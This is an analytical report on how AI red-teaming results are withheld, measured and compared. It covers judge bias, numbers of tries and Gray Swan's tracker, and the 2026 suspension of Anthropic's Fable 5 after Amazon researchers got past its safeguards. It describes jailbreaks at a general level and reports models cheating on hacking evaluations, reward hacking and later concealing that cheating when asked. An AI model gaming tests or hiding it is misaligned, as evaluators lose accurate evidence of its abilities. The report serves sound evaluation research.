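Some redactions do less damage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to their most capable internal models. METR told readers that, except where the text noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether a company has removed a customer's name or the main reason to worry.

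### Are the reasons for secrecy good?

Developers say they withhold evidence mainly because criminals or competitors could use it. The risk from criminals is a convincing reason to withhold a working jailbreak, and perhaps a list of the subjects that a classifier handles worst, but not most of the details in the table above. Knowing that 2,000 bounty submissions failed, for example, doesn't help anyone attack Fable 5. The argument also weakens once the developer fixes the flaw, unless the same method works on other models.

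The argument about competitors is harder to assess because Anthropic presents it partly as a safety argument. The company told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. If faster progress is dangerous, keeping such information secret may protect the public, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

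Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra observes that social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which are often too vague to help. Publishing evidence also lets scientists who don't profit from faster development join the debate, and lets everyone judge whether an evaluator did a good job. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

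Her argument is strongest for methods of monitoring models or testing safeguards, because the public benefits when a competitor copies them. It is weaker for figures on computing power or training, which could help a competitor build a more dangerous model sooner. A sensible rule would treat the two differently and require a specific reason for each redaction.

When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's study, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White concedes that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Refusing a committee is harder to defend than redacting a public document, since its members could have read the evidence in confidence, an option White's letter doesn't discuss.

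At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This lets people other than the company's managers compare the public version with the full one, but the public has to trust the committee.

### Disclosing the choices behind a test

Even a complete set of results can hide choices that affect what the results mean. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task.

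Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, so the model scores 80 per cent. It would score 60 per cent if refusals counted as failures, and 75 per cent if they were left out. OpenAI's choice is cautious, because it is more likely to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss one. But it is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and Martino Lena objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

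The proposed remedy is for the European Union's AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make such judgements. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why. The office could compare their choices and challenge unusual ones, but it wouldn't tell developers what to choose. European rules already require some justifications, though developers largely decide what counts as relevant.

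For red-teaming, the list might include when to stop testing. Anthropic would have had to explain why it released Fable 5 while UK AISI was still improving its attack, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Companies could give empty answers, especially since Martino Lena would not require regulators to define what counts as a good justification. Such answers would still be easier to challenge if other developers had answered the same question properly.

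## Can one model's test results be compared with another's?

System cards give precise figures for tests that differ in many ways, so readers can easily misjudge which model is safer. Suppose two publishers each sell a chatbot about detective novels, and each publishes an attack success rate for attempts to make the chatbot reveal an ending. The first reports 4 per cent and the second 10 per cent. The lower rate would not show that the first chatbot is safer if its publisher let schoolchildren ask one question each while the second gave professional hackers a week.

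Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that the evidence behind comparisons of models' test results is often unsound. They also set out what would make a comparison sound, starting with an analogy from medicine.

### What does a success rate estimate?

In one example, 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40 per cent on the standard one. Nobody can dispute those figures as a description of the patients in the trial. But doctors care about future patients, so they use the figures to estimate survival in a larger population. Even if survival is higher, the new treatment may not be better overall, since it may have worse side effects or cost too much.

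An attack success rate is also an estimate. It estimates the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds, and that chance has no definite value until someone specifies the kind of attack. In the paper's account, a threat model does this by fixing three things:

- **Success criteria**, which determine what answers count as harmful. For the chatbot, they would settle whether a heavy hint about the gardener counts.
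- **A distribution of goals**, meaning what attackers want and how often they want it. Most readers might ask about bestsellers and only a few about obscure novels.
- **Conditions of attack**, such as the attackers' access, tools, knowledge and budget.

Testers can only approximate the success criteria and the full range of things attackers might want. They use a judge for the first and a list of test requests for the second.

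Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing red-teaming results. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Red-teaming studies often make comparisons that fail this requirement, much like comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

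Running the same test on two models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because one model's training data may have included the questions. The tests also don't have to be identical. For example, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada would need different requests in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech for both.

Defining a successful attack on Fable 5 poses an unusual problem, because Opus 4.8 usually answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. If Opus 4.8 helps the attacker, one tester might count a success because the attacker got help, while another might count a failure because the attacker didn't get access to Fable 5's greater abilities. Either rule is reasonable, but success rates measured under different rules aren't comparable.

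Test conditions can reverse the ranking of two models, even when the same company runs the tests. Anthropic measured how often its models behaved appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Through the API, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 58 per cent of conversations and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 74 per cent. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which gives the model standing instructions, Fable 5 scored 96 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 82 per cent. The error margins for the API scores overlap, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a company building on the API and a person using the chat service could reasonably prefer different models.

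### How many tries does the attacker get?

The number of tries has a large effect on the result. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Comparing two models' failure rates can mislead if the tests allowed different numbers of tries. Suppose one model's safeguards fail on 1 per cent of tries and a competitor's fail on 2 per cent. Over 50 tries, the first model's safeguards will fail at least once about 39 per cent of the time, and the competitor's about 64 per cent. If the first developer publishes its 50-try figure and the competitor publishes its single-try figure, the competitor's model will look almost 20 times safer, although its safeguards are twice as likely to fail on any given try.

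Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in a 2023 study of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The study reported success rates of 89 per cent for the first method and 31 per cent for the second. The study's researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer with the second. A request that succeeds only 1 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time, so the extra tries alone could explain the first method's higher rate.

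The Microsoft team then tested how often repeating a request works without any jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and put each one, unaltered, to a version of Llama 2 up to 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31 per cent for the same requests with one try each, and 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a developer assessing a sophisticated jailbreak with a reported success rate of 88 per cent should also check how often plain repetition works.

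Readers usually can't use the formula to convert one kind of rate into the other, because some requests succeed more often than others. Imagine two chatbots that each guard 100 endings. The first leaks each ending on 1 per cent of tries. The second always leaks one particular ending and never leaks the other 99. Both have a success rate of 1 per cent when testers try each ending once. After 50 tries per ending, the first has leaked about 39 endings and the second has still leaked only one.

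The Microsoft team saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. As they made its answers more varied, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent at most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, and repetition turned those small chances into successes. A reader therefore needs the results for each request, as well as the average, to predict the effect of repetition.

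Published success rates also differ in whether attackers may use a different jailbreak for each goal. Suppose testers have ten jailbreaks and ten goals, and each jailbreak achieves a different goal. Their success rate is 100 per cent if they may choose the best jailbreak for each goal, but 10 per cent if they must use the same one for all ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found two well-known studies that used the same name, "Top-1", for these two different measures.

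### Are the requests equally hard?

A test can also mislead because of the requests it contains. Ten of the 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues were about political activities, and the best attack succeeded on these more than 80 per cent of the time against two OpenAI models. The Microsoft team compared the ten requests with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering them would clearly have broken the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten might have been behaving mostly as its developer intended.

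Unequal test difficulty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 20 per cent of easy attacks and 2 per cent of hard ones succeed against model X, while 30 per cent and 4 per cent succeed against model Y. X is safer against both kinds. But if easy attacks make up 80 per cent of X's test and only 20 per cent of Y's, the overall success rates are 16.4 per cent against X and 9.2 per cent against Y, which makes Y look much safer.

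The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. Anthropic warns readers not to compare its scores for long conversations across categories, because some have harder marking rules than others. Similar caution applies to the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's finding that attacks on Fable 5 succeeded far more often for misinformation than for hacking, since the misinformation requests may have been easier. The institute's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on hacking is more reliable because it ran the same types of attack on both models.

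Comparing a model's results across subject areas makes sense if the test requests match what people ask in real use. The comparison then shows which kind of harmful answer the model gives more often in practice, but not which of its safeguards is weaker.

### Does the judge treat every model alike?

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real successes, and it counts some failures as successes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes the judge recognises, and f the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The rate it reports will on average be

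t × α + f × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on systems A and B both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. But the success rates based on its verdicts are 46 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. Per 100 answers from A, the judge correctly flags 38 of the 50 real successes and wrongly flags 8 failures as successes. For B, it flags 45 correctly and 15 wrongly. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem, since the accuracy is the same for both.

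The choice of judge has changed how models rank. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak on two Claude models, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the ranking. The researchers also found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely saw with other models.

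False alarms matter most when safeguards are good. If only 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of failed attacks as successes, the measured success rate will be about 1.1 per cent, and nearly all of the flagged attacks will be false alarms. Testers who compare two well-protected systems therefore need to check apparent successes by hand or with a stricter second judge.

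Capability evaluations have a similar problem. Many hacking tests count a task as passed when the model submits a secret string hidden in the target system, but a model can sometimes find that string without hacking. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and checked every run (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold, while one model did not cheat at all. Automatic scoring that ignores cheating therefore inflates some models' results far more than others'.

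Dreadnode then warned the models, in its strictest instructions, that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI saw cheating in all five frontier models it tested on hacking tasks, and that most of them did not disclose it when asked. Evaluators need to inspect the runs because they can't rely on strict instructions to prevent cheating or on models to report it.

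### Were Fable 5's safeguards better than any before?

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, it claimed that the model's safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* bases this claim on thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff.

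A test allows a comparison between models only if it runs at least two of them under similar conditions, and most of the tests in the system card don't.

| Test | Models compared with Fable 5 | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | Strong for earlier Claude models, on short tasks |
| Unnamed partner | All models it had tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Some, for single requests and public jailbreaks |
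| UK AISI | None | None |
| Bug bounties | None with older safeguards | None |
| Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE | None with older safeguards | None |

The automated attacker provides the best evidence. It tried the same kind of task on each model, and the gap between Fable 5 and the older models is too large to be explained by small flaws in the judging. But Anthropic had trained the new classifiers on similar attacks, and the test included no model from another company.

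The claim about "any" earlier model therefore rests mainly on the unnamed partner's tests, which ranked Fable 5 above every other model the partner had tested. Anthropic names only two of those models, both its own. The partner used only public jailbreaks, so a model whose developer had prepared less for them might have done worse even if it was no easier for a determined attacker to break.

UK AISI warned Anthropic that the time and effort it spent were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the results were not directly comparable with its tests of other models. The warning also applies to Anthropic's critics. UK AISI's first jailbreak took only a few hours, but this doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards were weaker than those of a model that took the institute longer to jailbreak.

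The bounty could support the claim if Gray Swan had offered the same people the same rewards for breaking an older model's safeguards. Without that comparison, the small number of successes could be due to unusually strong safeguards or unusually hard tasks.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, older models did slightly better than Fable 5. The test covered all kinds of harmful requests and made no special effort to disguise them. Through the API, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9 per cent of these requests, compared with 97.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 97.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic averaged the older models' results with and without extended reasoning but tested Fable 5 only with it. Fable 5 also refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8, 0.01 per cent against 0.35, so the two models may balance caution and helpfulness differently. These results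 are a reason to limit Anthropic's claim to hacking, the subject of the dispute.

Whether one model's safeguards are "more effective" than another's depends partly on their side effects. Anthropic cited users' complaints about overly broad blocking as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. A fair comparison would also report how much legitimate work each model's safeguards block.

Better safeguards don't necessarily make a model safer overall, either. The automated attacker succeeded about 11 times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. But without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 produced working Firefox exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If the same ratios held for serious attacks, which these tests do not establish, the two differences would nearly cancel out. That would fit Anthropic's more modest claim, in the same statement, that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those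 of models already in use.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that Fable 5 resisted automated attacks on short hacking tasks much better than earlier Claude models did. The Italian institute's later hacking results also suggest this. When Anthropic made its broader claim, it was unproven that Fable 5's safeguards were also better than those of every OpenAI or Google model.

### How can testers make a fair comparison?

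The simplest way to compare models is to have the same attackers attempt the same tasks on each one, with the same budget and the same judge. Each of these conditions is harder to arrange than it sounds.

People learn as they work, so a team that attacks one model in the first week will be better prepared for another in the second. Organisers can randomise the order in which teams attack the models, or divide the attackers among the models at random, as researchers do with patients in a drug trial. They also have to decide whether an equal budget means equal hours, messages or money. With equal money, attackers get more tries at a cheap model than at an expensive one.

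Reusing a fixed list of attacks avoids the problem of learning and is useful for checking whether old weaknesses have returned. However, attacks developed against one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the second model's general strength, and a new attacker would adapt. To learn how well safeguards withstand a determined opponent, testers have to let attackers adapt to each model.

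Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity before measuring it, checking that the test requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model. They also found that testers often can't correct errors afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs. If a tester changes the tasks, it has to run the older models again, as Anthropic did when it revised its automated test in September.

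UK AISI measures the hacking ability of models from different companies on simulated networks, which allows their results to be compared, but small differences over a few attempts may be due to chance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 completed one of these simulations in six of ten attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview. On another, an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in none. If Mythos 5 also had ten attempts and the two models were equally able, all three successes would still go to one of them about a fifth of the time, so the gap is only weak evidence that the older model is better. UK AISI drew no strong conclusion about Mythos 5's ability to attack industrial systems.

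Large contests reduce the role of chance in comparisons between models. Gray Swan, which ran Fable 5's bounties, also holds competitions in which people attack models from many companies. In one, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models by hiding instructions in material the models would read, and every model had weaknesses, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. The company relaunched its contests in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

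Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 24 models by the share of messages that broke their safeguards in a contest from 16 to 27 November. Gray Swan doesn't tell participants which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't scare them off. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3 per cent, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, at 11.4 per cent. If every message had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 231 messages for an even chance of breaking the first model and six for the second.

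The rates still depend on who took part. Of 4,508 participants, only 1,179 broke any model, but those who did averaged about 133 breaks each. A few people who found one good trick and reused it could therefore raise a model's rate considerably. Reporting how many people broke each model, and how long they took, would make the ranking more informative.

### What does Gray Swan's tracker measure?

Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December to collect independent safety tests in one place. News coverage focused on its ranking for reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and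 Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

All 20 models took the same test, and the largest differences between them are far too big to be explained by small errors in judging. But the test measures how an agent behaves when an ordinary user gives it an ordinary task, not when someone is trying to get past its safeguards. A model could complete every task honestly and still help a criminal who had a good jailbreak, so the ranking can't show which model's safeguards are hardest to break.

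Two of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measure resistance to jailbreaks. They cover requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and report the chance that one attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan gives rates of 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If the judge's false alarm rate differed by one percentage point between the two OpenAI models, that alone could produce the gap between them.

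The gap between Astra and Neon is harder to explain away, but testing only a single attempt makes both models look safer than they would be against a persistent attacker. If every request were equally hard and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 51 per cent of the time against Astra and 95 per cent of the time against Neon.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions the way the Microsoft team checked those about politics. Gray Swan also does business with at least one company it ranks, since it ran Anthropic's bounties.

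The tracker's four categories of catastrophic risk are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They do not include help with hacking, the subject of the dispute over Fable 5. To compare companies' safeguards against hacking, expert teams would need to work on long tasks, with equal time and access to each model. UK AISI has attacked safeguards from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has the experience to run such a test, but it can only include models that developers agree to share.

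## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn after launch, and did its test record help?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after launch. The US Commerce Department had forbidden it to let foreign nationals use the model, and the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Officials acted after Amazon reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic cited its pre-launch tests in its defence, but the ban stayed in force for 18 days.

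Much of the story comes from unnamed sources on one side or the other. The government did not publish its order, although Bloomberg obtained a copy. Amazon won't discuss what it told officials.

### From launch to shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that nobody objected. Another person close to the company told teiss, a news site, that officials had helped test the model and approved its release. If that is true, the government changed its mind within three days.

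That week, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon had little to gain from harming Anthropic. According to GeekWire, Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more.

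The report reached the government partly by chance, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

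Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides could be partly right if Anthropic offered to investigate but kept the model online in the meantime.

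The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 was available to anyone. Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

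### What kind of order was it?

Export-control law limits the goods, software and technical knowledge that US companies may send abroad. Changing the rules usually involves a public process, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also privately notify a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. This notice, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

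Lawyers guessed that Anthropic had received a letter of this kind, and the copy Bloomberg published on 16 June confirmed it. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

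He did cite two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

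The order was far broader than earlier letters, which typically restricted dealings with particular buyers. It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, although the military-intelligence rule applies only to certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person.

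The department also treated using a model as exporting it. Under existing law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers, not the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

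*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by Loveless, also presents a case for the government's side: that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses they exist to govern. The department could also argue that access amounts to a transfer because foreign users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument, since people can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export.

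Rozenshtein discusses a theory under which red-teaming results would matter legally. Under this theory, a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. A ban on all foreign access would be easier to justify if the safeguards failed to block such answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI disagreed, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

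### What did Amazon's report show?

Anthropic gave its fullest account on 30 June, saying that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic had mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

Officials described a much more serious failure. Sacks wrote that the technique got past the barrier between the public model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reports that the technique unlocked the more advanced model's full abilities, but cites no test result to support this.

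Anthropic gave a copy of the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on an international export-control agreement. She concluded that the researchers had not meaningfully bypassed the safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The researchers had given Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but they eventually got it to write scripts that check whether a flaw has been patched, a test defenders run every day.

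That first refusal shows that the safeguards were supposed to block something the researchers later obtained. Anthropic called it a borderline case, within the safety margin of probably harmless requests. That description is reasonable for the vulnerabilities alone, but less clearly so for the exploit code, since Anthropic's own categories list exploit development as a high-risk use that the classifiers should block.

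Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If attackers can get the same help from models that remain available, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop them.

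The retest has two limits. Anthropic ran it and didn't report how many attempts each model needed. It also used only the tasks in Amazon's report, which weaker models can do. Anthropic can fairly reply that the trick used on Fable 5 exposed no new capability in those tasks, but the retest doesn't show whether the same trick would work on tasks that weaker models can't do.

For Fable 5, this would mean trying Amazon's technique on tasks that only Mythos-class models can complete. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only what the researchers obtained, and they might have obtained more with further work. The pre-launch tests had the same gap, because Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually do.

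### The case for the order

Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, then released the same underlying model publicly as Fable 5, with safeguards added. If those safeguards have a flaw, a government can reasonably want the model offline while experts assess how serious the flaw is, because Anthropic could restore Fable 5 later but couldn't take back an exploit that a foreign intelligence service had already obtained.

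This also explains why the retest did not settle the matter for officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Showing that GPT-5.5 can also do the easy tasks would do little to reassure someone worried about the hidden abilities of the model behind Fable 5.

An unnamed senior official quoted by Fox Business accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in how it responded to the warning, not in how it had tested the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Whether this criticism is fair depends on how much time Anthropic had. Ninety minutes is very little time to judge a jailbreak, though Amazon had already told the company about it.

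In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the government had not simply taken Amazon's word. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He added that CAISI, not his bureau, carries out such assessments, and that the letter had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one.

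### Anthropic's defence and its supporters

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming, some of it by the US government. It had said at launch that people would find narrower ones. It planned to limit the damage by making jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and by monitoring for attacks, and it kept customer data for 30 days partly for this purpose. The company argued that no developer could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

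Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

Security experts quickly came to its support in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer. By 14 June the letter had more than 40 signatories, including the head of the security company Sophos and a researcher at Nvidia. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also wanted companies to have appropriate time to fix problems before the government acts, according to Defense One (2026).

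The signatories understood the defensive work that the order interrupted, and some worked for companies with no obvious reason to protect Anthropic. Stamos also argued that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a complete attack without human help. But Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it differs in this respect only if its safeguards work, and the dispute was about whether they did.

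Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to infect a machine with ransomware. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, but it equally supports Jassy's worry about all frontier models.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Many critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or be used for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export limits on frontier models may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility raised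 serious questions about its motives.

Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes, and some evidence supports him. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. Officials may therefore have distrusted Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

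Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that OpenAI also limited a launch at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of approved customers. Anthropic, by contrast, received an order backed by the threat of prosecution, after it had launched Fable 5.

Trump's remarks don't settle the question. He told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic as a national-security threat the week before. In the same interview, he said he no longer saw it as one and that the company had "behaved very responsibly" since the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

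In August, a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's label unlawful and wrote that invoking national security did not entitle the government to retaliate against critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel label imposed under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither ruling concerned the Commerce Department's order, so both are weak evidence about why Lutnick issued it.

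### Did the test record answer the government's concern?

The dispute involved several questions, and the pre-launch tests addressed only some of them.

| Question | Evidence from before launch | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can one technique unlock most hacking tasks? | No tester found a universal jailbreak | A finished test by UK AISI |
| Can skilled testers get some forbidden help? | Yes, UK AISI got answers to single queries within hours | Very little, since Amazon's result was no surprise |
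| Does Amazon's technique give attackers anything new? | None, because Amazon reported it after launch | Tests of the technique on harder tasks |
| Could a foreign intelligence service get access to Mythos 5? | None from the tests of Fable 5's safeguards | Evidence about the security of Anthropic's partners |
| Will Anthropic fix a newly reported flaw quickly? | A promise of quick updates if someone published a universal jailbreak | An agreed response to narrower flaws |

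Anthropic's strongest evidence was about universal jailbreaks, but neither Sacks nor Lutnick had publicly claimed that Amazon found one. Officials were worried about a particular bypass and about who might gain access. Thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak make it less likely that a narrow one will develop into something worse, but they don't show what Amazon's technique could do.

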